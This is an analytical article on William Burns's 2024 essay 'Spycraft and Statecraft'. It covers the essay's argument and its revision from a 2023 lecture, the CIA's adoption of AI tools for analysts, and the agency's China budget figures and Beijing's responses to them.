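# William J. Burns's 2024 Essay "Spycraft and Statecraft"

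## The essay, its author and its argument

William J. Burns wrote the essay *Spycraft and Statecraft* (2024) while he was director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the main foreign spy service of the United States. It describes how the agency was changing for an age of rivalry with China and Russia. *Foreign Affairs* published the essay online on 30 January 2024. The Foreign Service Journal (2024), which reprinted a few lines, gives the same date. The print version is on pages 74 to 85 of Foreign Affairs' *Does Peace Have a Chance?* (2024), the March/April issue (volume 103, number 2). Some citations wrongly place it in the January/February issue.

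Burns was a career diplomat before he led the CIA. He joined the Foreign Service in 1982, served as ambassador to Jordan and then to Russia (2005 to 2008), and retired in 2014 as deputy secretary of state. According to The Cipher Brief, he opened secret talks with Iran in 2013 that helped lead to the 2015 nuclear deal. After retiring, he ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, until President Joe Biden chose him to lead the CIA. He was its director from March 2021 to January 2025.

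### What the CIA does

According to its website, the CIA collects foreign intelligence, analyzes it, and conducts covert action (operations abroad in which the American government hides its role) when the president orders it. The agency also says that it makes neither policy nor policy recommendations. In an overview of its legal guidelines, it describes its collection of intelligence more bluntly: "In short, the CIA conducts espionage."

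Operations officers do the spying by recruiting and meeting secret sources, usually abroad. Analysts weigh the collected information and write assessments for policymakers. A 2021 version of the CIA's *Organization* page describes analysts as puzzle-solvers who often have pieces missing. Both groups speak of their "tradecraft". Operations officers mean their working methods, such as how to reach a meeting without being followed by the local security service, while analysts mean the standards for reaching and stating a judgment.

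Intelligence is also classified by its source. Human intelligence, or HUMINT, is information obtained from people, who in Burns's essay are nearly always sources recruited in secret. The official usage is broader. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?* notes that military attachés and other officers who work openly do most of the government's HUMINT collection. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, comes from material that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as news, social media and commercial databases.

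### The argument in order

Burns opens with a short history of spying, from the invisible ink of the Revolutionary War to the U-2 spy plane. He then argues that the test for intelligence services is to anticipate the rare large shifts in world politics and help policymakers through them. He calls such shifts "plastic moments", and he thinks the United States is in one as consequential as the start of the Cold War. China is rising, Russia wants to recover lost power, and the United States no longer has uncontested primacy. A revolution in technology is also giving adversaries new ways to confuse the CIA, evade it and spy on it.

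Burns's thesis is that, despite these changes, espionage "remains an interplay between humans and technology". Only people can collect certain secrets and carry out certain operations, so better machines do not make spies obsolete. But a service that neglects technology will fail. Operations officers therefore need tools and tradecraft that hold up under constant electronic surveillance, and analysts need artificial intelligence (AI) models that can process enormous quantities of open and secret material while leaving the judgment to the analysts.

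The next three parts are about world politics. The first, on Russia, is the most heated in the essay. Burns argues that President Vladimir Putin cannot imagine Russia as a great power without control of Ukraine, and that the war Putin started to gain that control has already failed on many levels. He writes that at least 315,000 Russian soldiers have been killed or wounded and two-thirds of Russia's prewar tank inventory has been destroyed, while NATO has grown. He thinks the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin's brief mutiny in June 2023 exposed some of the dysfunction behind Putin's image of control. Burns does not predict an easy year for Ukraine. He argues that Western arms will decide a great deal, that they cost the United States less than five percent of its defense budget, and that cutting them off would be "an own goal of historic proportions". This is in effect a policy recommendation,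 although the CIA, which Burns led at the time, professes to make none.

Burns also connects the war in Ukraine to competition with China, which he describes as the only rival with both the intent to reshape the international order and the power to do it. He objects less to China's rise than to its repression at home, partnership with Putin and threats against Taiwan. In his account, President Xi Jinping thought the United States was in decline, and the Western response in Ukraine surprised him. Burns therefore argues that abandoning Ukraine would make China bolder, and that arming Ukraine helps Taiwan rather than competing with its needs. Because the American and Chinese economies remain closely linked, he favors diversifying supplies of critical minerals and technologies. He adds that a growing "hedging middle" of countries will not choose between Washington and Beijing.

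The Middle East gets the shortest treatment of the three. Burns, who had worked on the region for much of four decades, writes that he had rarely seen it "more tangled or explosive" than after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. He discusses the war in Gaza, the hostages, Palestinian statehood, and Iran and its allied militias, and concludes that the United States cannot solve these problems alone but that nobody will manage them without it.

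The essay then turns to the CIA itself, and one observation links the two halves. Both main rivals are led by autocrats with small, closed circles of advisers, so it is "both more important and more difficult than ever" to learn what the leaders intend. A satellite can photograph an army at a border, but only a handful of people may know whether the leader means to use it. This is the argument for human sources, though Burns leaves most of it implicit, and it is incomplete because an intercepted conversation can also reveal an intention. His best example is the invasion of Ukraine. The CIA and its partners gave early and accurate warning, and Biden sent Burns to Moscow in November 2021 to tell the Russians that Washington knew. The example does not settle the matter, because Burns does not disclose whether the warning came from agents, intercepts, satellites or all of them together.

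Burns then turns to "strategic declassification", the publication of selected secrets to undercut rivals and rally allies. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the American and British governments exposed Russian plans to stage attacks that Moscow could blame on Ukraine. Burns credits this and later disclosures with denying Putin his cover stories. He also sees an opportunity to recruit Russians disaffected by the war.

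Burns's main point about the agency's reorganization is that China now comes first in both funding and structure. The CIA has a new mission center for China, a unit that brings together officers from several directorates, the agency's career branches for analysis, operations and other work. *Ask Molly* (2024), the CIA's question-and-answer column for the public, compares directorates to the branches of the armed services and mission centers to the combatant commands that draw on them. The Intercept (2015) reported on the creation of this arrangement under an earlier director, John Brennan, who wanted to "cover the entire universe, regionally and functionally". Burns insists that the priority on China does not excuse the CIA from its other work, including counterterrorism and countering the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid.

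Burns begins his discussion of technology by explaining that street cameras, facial recognition and the mining of large datasets can reveal an operations officer's movements, which puts the source at risk as well. He argues that the CIA can use the same technology against its rivals. As steps toward this, he reports that the agency has appointed its first chief technology officer and set up a mission center for partnerships with private companies. He also writes briefly that AI will help analysts, not replace them.

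Burns then turns to foreign partners and to "intelligence diplomacy", the use of intelligence officers and shared intelligence to deal with allies and adversaries. A spy chief can meet people without seeming to recognize their government, which a diplomat cannot do. Burns's example is his trip to Kabul in August 2021 to see the leaders of the Taliban. Just Security, an online journal of national security law and policy, described this use of a CIA director as a distinct change from past administrations.

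The last part of the essay is about the CIA's workforce. Burns reports better medical care, more flexible careers for technologists, faster hiring, record hiring of women and minority officers, and more applicants in 2023 than in any year since the aftermath of the September 11 attacks. He calls the CIA "a resolutely apolitical institution" and ends with a note from his father, an army officer, about the pride of serving one's country.

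### Proportions and evidence

Spycraft comes first in the title, but more of the essay is about statecraft than a reader might expect. It runs to about 4,040 words, divided roughly as follows.

| Part of the essay | Words (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Opening and thesis | 645 |
| Russia and Ukraine | 720 |
| China | 630 |
| Middle East | 305 |
| The CIA's operations and reorganization | 760 |
| Technology | 300 |
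| Foreign partners and intelligence diplomacy | 250 |
| Workforce | 430 |

The three parts on world politics make up about two-fifths of the essay and never mention the CIA by name. A former deputy secretary of state could have published them. AI appears in six sentences, about 170 words or four percent of the text, and one of those sentences only lists it between microchips and quantum computing. AI matters to the thesis because it is the main example of what technology can do for analysts, but the essay does not offer a worked-out view of it.

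"Spycraft and Statecraft" is also a serving director's public case for his own agency, and much of it rests on facts that outsiders cannot see. Burns reports that the share of the CIA's budget devoted to China more than doubled in two years, but not what the share was. He says hiring takes a quarter of the time it once did, but gives neither the old figure nor the new one. He assures readers that the CIA is not wasting its chance to recruit Russians, though he could hardly publish the results. He names no AI tools and describes no use for them beyond digesting material faster. He also concedes that mistakes have "sometimes marred" the agency's history, but specifies none. The claims may still be true, and some can be checked, such as the existence of the new mission centers or the disclosures before the invasion. But a director has applicants to attract and foreign sources to reassure, and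 the secrecy that protects those sources also prevents outsiders from testing his other favorable claims.

### The Ditchley lecture

Much of the essay revises the annual lecture Burns gave on 1 July 2023 at Ditchley Park, a conference house near Oxford. The transcript, Burns's *A World Transformed and the Role of Intelligence* (2023), already contains the "plastic moment", the account of Putin's fixation on Ukraine, the hedging middle, the China mission center and the visit to Kabul, often in nearly the same words. A few phrases are older. The lecture's remark that America has ceased to be "the only big kid on the geopolitical block" comes from the summary of Burns's *The Lost Art of American Diplomacy* (2019). That earlier essay, which appeared in Foreign Affairs (2019), also describes diplomacy as working "out of sight and out of mind", a phrase Burns was applying to spies by 2023 and kept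 in the 2024 essay.

"Spycraft and Statecraft" adds a section on the Middle East and a plea to keep aid flowing to Ukraine. The additions partly reflect events, as Burns gave the Ditchley lecture three months before the Hamas attack. More surprisingly, he cut climate change to two passing mentions. In the lecture he had named three features of the new world: competition with China and Russia, "problems without passports" such as climate change and pandemics, and the revolution in technology. He had called the shared problems an equal threat to international order and dwelt on the wildfire smoke that had hidden the Potomac from CIA headquarters.

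Burns also changed the passages on technology. The two texts are almost identical on human spying. He told the Ditchley audience that "there will always be secrets we need a human to collect", while in the essay he made the slightly weaker claim that there "will continue to be" such secrets. He added a sentence about an interplay between humans and technology, and a remark that advances in signals intelligence have not made human operations irrelevant, "as some have predicted". The lecture contains the elements of the essay's thesis, but Burns had not yet combined them into one.

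Burns discusses AI in general more briefly and calmly in the essay than in the lecture. The essay omits the lecture's mention of ChatGPT, then seven months old, and of newer models that outperformed people on graduate entrance exams. It also omits his description of a "hockey stick" curve of progress that was outrunning the capacity to govern such technologies, his warning of catastrophe from misused biotechnology, and his call for some basic partnership between rivals to set "rules of the road".

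The sentence on AI and analysts changed most between the Ditchley lecture and the essay. In the lecture, Burns said that AI, "when harnessed properly", could find patterns and trends in vast amounts of data "that the human mind can't", and so free officers for the judgments they make best. The essay keeps the point about freeing officers nearly word for word, but now Burns writes that the CIA is developing tools to "help digest all that material faster and more efficiently". He no longer says that AI can find what people can't, and he drops the condition about proper use. He then adds a sentence with no counterpart in the lecture: "AI won't replace human analysts, but it is already empowering them."

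## Whether AI helps analysts or replaces them

Burns predicts that AI will empower analysts, not replace them. This depends on people continuing to judge what information means while machines digest it. Technology is primarily a danger to operations officers, but Burns thinks they can adapt to it. That claim has needed less revision since 2024 than his prediction about analysts.

### Spying under constant surveillance

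Burns lists data mining among the threats to operations officers, along with street cameras and facial recognition. Data mining is subtler than the other two because no single record has to look suspicious. A late taxi ride and a phone that goes silent for two hours are both ordinary, but a computer that compares thousands of visitors may show that very few have both. Old records can also expose an officer who takes on a new identity. Harding, in *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, points out that a rival service can use video and a person's "digital dust" to identify an officer under cover.

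Burns gives no examples of how the CIA could use the same technology against its rivals, presumably on purpose. His former colleague Jennifer Ewbank, who ran the agency's digital directorate until early 2024, gives a few in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. She writes that AI can identify potential sources, reconstruct the daily habits of someone the CIA hopes to recruit, and assess the electronic surveillance that officers have to move through. She doesn't report what AI has achieved in any of these tasks.

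Burns does not claim that these gains cancel the losses, and they probably don't. A foreign service has to break into street cameras that the local government already owns. John Ratcliffe (2025), Donald Trump's choice to succeed Burns, told the Senate in January 2025 that pervasive surveillance technology was presenting "unprecedented challenges" to collecting human intelligence.

As the job gets harder, more depends on Burns's other claim, that only people can collect some secrets. Ewbank agrees, and expects growing cyber threats to strengthen the claim. One plausible reason is that leaders who fear hackers will keep more off their networks. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, predicts that AI will weaken the security of electronic communications, and that officers will therefore return to dead drops (leaving material at a hidden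 spot for someone else to collect) and brush passes (handing it over while walking past). If so, AI will make some old tradecraft more useful, which fits well with Burns's picture of an interplay between humans and machines.

### What OSIRIS did in 2024

Burns promised analysts AI tools that would process open and secret material together. When his essay appeared, the CIA had disclosed only one such tool in large-scale use, OSIRIS, which the agency's Open Source Enterprise, the division that gathers public information, had launched in 2023. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using it, according to *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024).

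The process begins with collection. The Open Source Enterprise and its predecessor have supplied the agencies with foreign print and broadcast media since 1941, and the division now also handles social media and commercial data. If soldiers surround a presidential palace, for example, local radio stations, newspapers and thousands of social media posts mention it in several languages. Software transcribes the audio, translates the text, and then sorts the items so that the few that matter come to the top. A large language model writes a summary with notes on where the information came from. The analyst can then ask a chatbot questions, such as which army units are involved. ExecutiveGov reported before the launch that analysts would be able to see the original sources and that the chatbot would cite sources in its answers.

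Analysts still write the assessments. Ewbank stresses that OSIRIS "does not produce analytic products" and suggests that analysts use the chatbot to question assumptions or explore alternative scenarios. Its role in 2024 therefore fit Burns's division of labor, but OSIRIS ran on unclassified information, which was only part of the material he had in mind. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, would not tell Bajak whether the agency was using generative AI for anything major on its classified networks.

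The best public evidence that such tools help comes from Sable Spear, a 2019 project in which the contractor Rhombus Power used AI to search mostly internet and dark-web data for people and companies in the Chinese fentanyl trade. Bajak reports that it found twice as many companies and 400 percent more people engaged in illegal or suspicious commerce than human-only analysis. Brian Drake, who coordinated the project for the Defense Intelligence Agency, said this would have been impossible without AI. The results support Burns's claim about digesting material faster, but they are counts of leads, and Bajak does not report how many proved correct, so it is unclear how much of the extra material was useful.

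### Error and oversight

Burns does not discuss what happens when AI is wrong or who oversees its use. His chief technology officer, Mulchandani, is franker about its flaws in Bajak (2024), *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*. He compares generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend" who can jolt you out of your usual way of thinking but also makes things up. He adds that the models can be biased and narrowly focused, which he calls the "rabbit hole" problem.

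Mulchandani's safeguard is that analysts must be able to explain, "with full certainty", the data they cite and how they reached their conclusions, so it matters that OSIRIS cites its sources. But an analyst who checks properly spends some of the time the tool has saved, a drawback Burns leaves out when he writes of freeing officers for other work.

Mulchandani also identified a legal difficulty. A model is most useful when it can search everything at once, but the agency keeps many collections of data apart, often because the law requires it rather than for secrecy. Other officials worried about private data inside the models. John Beieler, who led AI work at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, told Bajak that nobody could reliably remove one person's information from a trained model. He also feared that agencies would deploy a model quickly and, two or three years later,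 discover behavior "that we did not anticipate".

Linda Weissgold, who had retired as the CIA's head of analysis in 2023, doubted that presidents would ever accept "the black box just told me so" as the basis for a judgment. Better models will not necessarily solve this problem. An analyst has to give reasons that others can examine, and a correct answer without them may be of little use to a president deciding whether to risk lives.

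### Who should run open-source work

Burns describes an "avalanche" of open-source information but does not discuss whether a spy agency is the right body to deal with it. In *Open Secrets*, an essay in the same magazine's January/February 2023 issue, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2022) had already argued that it is not. She observes that most of the information in a typical intelligence report is unclassified or publicly available. She argues that agencies that prize secrets still treat this information as second-class because open-source officers have no agency with the budget, hiring power and say in decisions to champion their work.

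She therefore asks for a nineteenth intelligence agency, dedicated to open sources and separate from the CIA. It could hire engineers without waiting months or years for security clearances, and open offices where many of them live, in cities such as Austin and Seattle. It could also test new tools on unclassified material and pass the good ones to the secret agencies. Zegart (2023), in *Intelligence Community Reform with Think Tank Leaders*, made the same proposal to the House intelligence committee that February.

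Zegart thinks spies are still needed even when open sources are available. She writes that satellite images can reveal new Chinese missile silos but not what China's leaders intend to do with them. Burns agrees, though Zegart includes penetrating a rival's communications, as well as recruiting people close to its leader, among the ways to learn such intentions. They disagree about whether a service built to steal secrets will ever take public information seriously enough.

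Some of the best support for her diagnosis comes from inside the government. In June 2024 the CIA's history and research center invited about two dozen specialists to debate the question, and the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* published an account that September. Jason Barrett, the senior official for open-source intelligence across the agencies, estimated that open-source material could satisfy 60 to 70 percent of American intelligence requirements. Yet Randy Nixon, who headed the Open Source Enterprise, said that open-source budgets had been declining while the amount of information exploded.

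The participants disagreed about how to fix the problem. Besides a new agency, which might need 2,000 to 3,000 people and more than a billion dollars, they considered strengthening the existing offices, creating a small consortium with private firms, and handing nearly all the work to companies. Emily Harding, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that a new agency would be disruptive and no more likely than the present offices to get enough money. Daniel Richard, the second-ranking official in the CIA directorate that housed the Open Source Enterprise, made the CIA's case for keeping the existing structure in the same issue. He argued that sorting out a new one would probably take six months to a year, which the United States could not spare in its competition with China. But if Zegart is right that the neglect is built in, ending it would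 be worth a year's delay. Harding's objection is harder to answer, because a separate agency would still have to compete with the secret ones for funds.

In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) announced that the CIA had since replaced Richard's directorate with a Directorate of Mission Systems, which has no open-source duties. He did not explain in his prepared text where those duties had gone.

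### From digesting material to drafting judgments

Burns's successors have kept his promise to analysts while expanding the use of AI. On 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis described the agency's plans at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He expects all of the agency's analytic platforms to have AI "coworkers" within a couple of years. Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own, and the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

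Ellis said that an AI coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but it will help them draft key judgments and compare their drafts with tradecraft standards. Politico's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026) also lists testing conclusions among its tasks. These tasks go beyond the role Burns wanted for AI, which was to digest the material so that officers could supply the judgments. Key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, and may be the only part that matters to a busy policymaker. An analyst who corrects a machine's draft still exercises judgment, but starts from the machine's answer rather than the evidence.

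The first AI-generated report sounds like a larger step, and some news outlets described it in stronger terms than others. Government Executive reports only that the CIA used AI to generate it. Politico calls it "autonomous", and Semafor's headline is *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The CIA has not disclosed the subject, the model, the sources, the readers, how much people checked the report before it went out, or whether it was any good.

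Even the kind of report is uncertain. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026) attributes the report to the Directorate of Operations, but it is a blog account of Ellis's remarks and weak evidence on its own. If the account is correct, the milestone has less to do with analysts than the headlines suggest, because that directorate mainly passes on what sources have provided, while analysts elsewhere in the agency write the assessments. Turning a source's information into a standard report is closer to the digesting that Burns had in mind.

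Ratcliffe's speech on 30 June 2026 was mostly about speed. He said that before he took office, the agency needed as long as 24 months on average to acquire a new technology for general use, and then at least nine more for a security assessment. He aims to complete most purchases within six months, and he reported nearly 400 purchases in half a year. Like Burns's figures on hiring, these are a director's favorable numbers about his own reforms. If they are roughly right, Burns's mission center for private partnerships had not fixed the slow buying of technology by the time he left.

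Ratcliffe also rejected the caution that Beieler had voiced two years earlier. He said the agency cannot wait for a "risk-free approach" and will instead take "smart risks" and correct its course as it goes. He kept one limit, in terms Burns could have used, saying that "only people can decide which path to follow". It is unclear how that limit would work in practice. Insurance Journal (2026), reporting on the speech, notes that the guidelines did not directly settle how much human involvement the use of AI tools would require.

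Greater reliance on AI has also exposed a problem with private firms that Burns did not mention when he called their inventiveness an American advantage. The AI company Anthropic declined to lift its restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk". Ellis did not name the company, but said that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain it and would spread its business among several suppliers.

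### Forecasting as a test of judgment

Outsiders cannot compare the CIA's analysts with its AI systems, because the work of both is secret. The nearest public test of judgment is forecasting, since analysts often have to estimate how likely an event is, and forecasts can be checked against what happens. Bajak reports that Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine with 80 percent certainty four months ahead, but one success reported after the event is weak evidence without a count of the predictions that failed.

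Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more systematic test by giving AI programs, or bots, and professional forecasters the same questions and scoring them once the answers are known. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. This was a statistical tie, because if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93 percent of the time. About a year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

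| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | -11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | -8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | -17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | -20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | -1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | -0.26 | No |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer contest. Choosing the right bots mattered too, as a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below the professionals. But the bots' gains do not seem limited to one contest. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from a separate test against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It reports that AI has not matched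 its superforecasters in work for clients, though it concedes that the sample is small. It also objects that Metaculus asks only short-term questions, which is a fair point because the contest has to announce its results within months.

Intelligence analysis differs from these contests in other ways. Forecasters in the contests answer public questions that someone else has framed, they are given no secret sources, and no policymaker asks them what to make of the answers. Analysts also have to contend with deception. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defense intelligence officer quoted by Bajak, compares analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which an opponent steals your pieces and slips in others from a different puzzle. The forecasting results are therefore not evidence that AI could replace a CIA analyst. But they do weaken the assumption that machines merely process information while judgment belongs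 to people. Estimating what will happen from incomplete evidence is a large part of judgment, and the best bots now do it about as well as professionals on short-term public questions.

### When the summary shapes the judgment

An objection from within the intelligence agencies is that summarizing already involves judgment, because a summary contains decisions about what to leave out and how to describe the problem. This objection doesn't depend on bots having beaten forecasters. It challenges Burns's assumption that a machine can digest material without affecting the judgments analysts make afterwards. If the tool also proposes explanations, it influences which ones the analyst considers. Earlier technology mostly gave analysts more material or delivered it faster, but a language model can affect their reasoning at every stage. Its fluent prose also makes its mistakes easy to trust, especially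 when the analyst is short of time.

AI can now produce new knowledge, as Anthropic showed in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), although critics sometimes claim otherwise. The rest of their objection does not depend on that claim. Overtrust may get worse as the models improve, because an analyst who rarely catches an error has less reason to keep looking.

Most of the proposed remedies concern tradecraft. Analysts would mark which parts of an assessment came from AI and record the prompts they used. They would keep formal methods of dissent, such as assigning a colleague to argue the opposite case, and consult several models so that one model's tendencies did not determine the agency's view. Training would cover the models' typical errors, and audit logs would let reviewers check whether a bad judgment began with the AI. The logs matter most for the AI coworkers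 Ellis described, which are meant to help draft judgments and also compare drafts with the standards, because a model could make an error in a draft and then miss it in the check. Ratcliffe's promise to correct course also depends on such records, but he did not mention any.

Junior analysts learn partly by working through raw material themselves and having a more experienced colleague critique their first attempts. If AI takes over the sorting and the first draft, they will get less of that practice, and in time the agency may have fewer people with the judgment that Burns wanted AI to give analysts more time to use.

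## China as the CIA's first priority

Burns writes that Russia "may pose the most immediate challenge", but China is "the bigger long-term threat" because no other rival has both the wish to remake the international order and the means to do it. Wars crowd out slow intelligence work. A spy service may need years to train a Mandarin speaker or win a Chinese official's trust, and setting aside people and money for China is one way to protect that work during the war in Ukraine.

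The most visible step was creating the China Mission Center, which the CIA (2021) announced on 7 October 2021 after reviews that Burns had started that spring. Burns calls it the agency's only mission center for a single country, which is true partly because the same reorganization closed two others. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, the CIA folded its North Korea and Iran centers, both created in 2017, back into regional ones. An unnamed official told VOA that the resources for those two countries would not change. By the same logic, creating a center for China did not in itself add resources for work on China.

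Burns is vaguer about the other measures. He writes that the CIA is hiring and training more Mandarin speakers. In NPR's *Transcript* (2025), an exit interview, Mary Louise Kelly reminded him that he had told her four years earlier he could use more. He replied that the agency had hired and trained more, but gave no number. He also writes that every part of the CIA now works on China, with more effort in Latin America, Africa and the Indo-Pacific. For example, an officer in an African capital might try to learn who is behind a Chinese bid for a port.

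The last measure is to quietly strengthen channels to Chinese intelligence, to prevent misunderstandings and "inadvertent collisions". According to the CIA's transcript (2024), Burns told a Financial Times festival in September 2024 that he had been to China twice in the past year. Richard Moore, then head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, added at the same event that both men had urged their Chinese counterparts to do more to stop the flow of dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses) that were helping Russia's war effort. The channels therefore carry policy complaints as well as the reassurances Burns describes in the essay.

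### What the budget figure means

Burns wrote that in two years the CIA had more than doubled "the percentage of our overall budget focused on China". He gave neither the percentage nor the total budget, which is secret, so his claim alone does not show how much the CIA spends on China. The Washington Times (2024) reports that outside analysts put the total at more than $15 billion a year. The table assumes a fixed total of $15 billion and uses two hypothetical starting shares.

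| Hypothetical change in share | China spending before | China spending after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | $0.75 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion |
| 10% to 20% | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |

The share doubles in both rows, but the second increase is twice as large. If the agency's total budget stays fixed, the second increase takes a tenth of it away from other work. That would make it harder to believe Burns's assurance that counterterrorism and other priorities will not suffer.

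Burns revealed China's share of the CIA's budget on stage in September 2024, when he said that the agency had tripled its China budget in three years and that it now made up about 20 percent of the total. He repeated both figures to NPR the following January. Klippenstein, in *CIA Director Dishes*, found it remarkable that the head of an agency with a secret budget could "casually rattle off" such numbers. *Intelligence partnership helps the US and UK stay ahead* (Burns and Moore, 2024), published in the Financial Times on the day of the stage appearance, calls China "the principal intelligence and geopolitical challenge of the 21st century" but gives no budget figure.

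The tripling of China spending over three years is consistent with the essay's claim that China's share of the budget doubled over two. If spending tripled while the total budget stayed the same, the share rose from about 6.7 percent to 20 percent. If the total grew by 15 percent over those three years, the share started at about 7.7 percent. Either rise could easily include a doubling within two years. With a total budget of $15 billion, the CIA would now be spending about $3 billion a year on China.

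Burns did not explain what counts as China spending. If an officer in an African capital starts asking about China's involvement in a port, the agency could count part of that officer's existing salary as China spending without spending anything new. Some of the growth in China spending may be such relabeling, and outsiders can't tell how much.

Several writers misreported Burns's statement that the CIA had more than doubled the percentage of its budget devoted to China. The Washington Times reported that the CIA had "doubled its budget to focus on the rising threat from China", which sounds as if the whole budget had doubled, though the article then quotes Burns correctly. *The CIA and the Dragonfly* (Taino, 2024), in the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera, described a 100 percent increase in the amount spent on China, rather than a more than twofold increase in its share of the budget.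 *CIA chief shows US is truculently set in its ways* (Zhang, 2024), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, made the largest error. It claimed that the share of "the overall US budget" devoted to China had more than doubled, but the federal budget is several hundred times the size of the CIA's.

The CIA's own journal published a version of this mistake. In *China's Thickening Information Fog*, Victor (2024) reports Burns as saying that the agency more than doubled its budget for China, but Burns wrote in the essay that China's share of the budget had more than doubled. Spending on China probably did more than double, because it must if the share does and the total doesn't shrink, and Burns later spoke of a tripling.

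### Beijing's replies

Zhang's comment, published on 1 February 2024, two days after the essay, judges the CIA by Burns's own standard that intelligence should help policymakers through rare shifts in world politics. Zhang argues that the CIA, with intelligence as its hammer, "is hitting the same old nails on the head", and that it feeds anxieties that come largely from American hubris when it could be helping Washington find "a less adversarial course". The general worry is reasonable, since an agency whose budget grows with a threat has a motive to find one. But Zhang's only recent example is the American claim that China was considering supplying weapons to Russia, which the comment calls baseless.

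In September 2024 Burns said that neither he nor Moore saw direct evidence of China providing weapons or munitions for use in Ukraine, though dual-use goods had helped Putin rebuild his defense industry. This does not settle whether the earlier claim was true, because China could have considered a sale and decided against it. China Daily also replied to the Financial Times article in *Spy chiefs brazen pots calling the kettle black* (2024), which called the accusations hollow in light of American and British hacking and spying.

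The Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, posted the official reply on WeChat on 18 February 2024, in Chinese and English. The English text is in Global Times' *You can do anything for intelligence while I shall do nothing against* (2024). Its footer credits the Ministry of Public Security, but the newspaper's own report, Global Times' *National security authority accuses CIA of 'bringing suit against its victims'* (2024), correctly names the Ministry of State Security.

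The ministry reported Burns's budget sentence more accurately than the newspapers did. It said that in such statements the CIA had "freely admitted its guilt". It also accused the United States of spying on China and then condemning China for defending itself, quoting the English proverb "one may steal a horse while another may not look over the hedge".

This defense was China's Counterespionage Law, which legislators had revised in 2023. Critics abroad said the revision stretched the meaning of national security, hurt business and exposed foreigners to arbitrary detention. The ministry blamed the CIA for these complaints and said the law does not affect normal business, scientific cooperation or academic exchange. It suggested that Burns's essay might have supplied the "reason" China needed to revise the law.

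If "reason" means cause, the dates rule this out. Legislators passed the revision in April 2023, nine months before the essay appeared. The ministry also cites Burns's remark at the Aspen Security Forum that the CIA had made progress in rebuilding its network in China, but he made it in July 2023, also after the revision passed. Only the older items on the ministry's list predate the revision: Burns's confirmation hearing in February 2021, where he said that outcompeting China would be key to American security, and the creation of the mission center in October 2021.

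A more generous reading is that the essay confirmed a threat Chinese legislators already had reason to fear. That is fair, since any government would strengthen its defenses against an intelligence service that was openly spending more to spy on it. But the threat doesn't show that the law is well written or that the police can distinguish spies from consultants. Victor writes that in 2023 Chinese police questioned staff at an American consulting firm and detained staff at an American due-diligence firm, after which the US Chamber of Commerce warned of greater risks in doing business in China. Both incidents happened before the revised law took effect that July, so they aren't evidence of how it works in practice, but they help explain why foreign companies were slow to believe the ministry's assurances.

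### A thinner flow of information from China

Victor's study, published in September 2024, cites Burns's essay to show how much attention the CIA now gives China. Victor, who has worked as a senior China analyst at the Defense Department, warns that China's own restrictions are making the country harder to understand, and collects measures of this change. The trend differs from the "avalanche" of open-source information that Burns describes, which is not specific to China.

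| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times correspondents in China | 12 (2008) | 2 (2024) |
| American students in China | 15,000 a year (early 2010s) | 700 (2023) |
| Top-level policy documents that ministries published | 88% (2015) | 68% (2022) |

In 2023 foreign subscribers also lost much of their access to China's main archive of academic journals and theses. Some access returned in 2024, but some journals on national security remained closed. In the summer of 2023 the government stopped publishing youth unemployment figures after the rate reached a record 21.3 percent. It resumed in January 2024 with a new method, which gave a rate of 14.9 percent. Economists disagree about whether the new method is better or merely hides the problem.

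Victor gives four causes: Xi's concern with internal security, the fear that foreigners will use information as a weapon, American and Chinese restrictions that increasingly provoke each other, and the concentration of power around Xi. The last is perhaps the most important, because it reduces the number of people who have sensitive information at all, while censorship only stops people from sharing what they know. Chinese academics and diplomats who could once explain their leaders' thinking to foreigners are now often outside the decision-making circle themselves. This fits Burns's remark about autocrats with small groups of advisers, and it makes his operations officers' work harder because Chinese security can watch a small group more easily.

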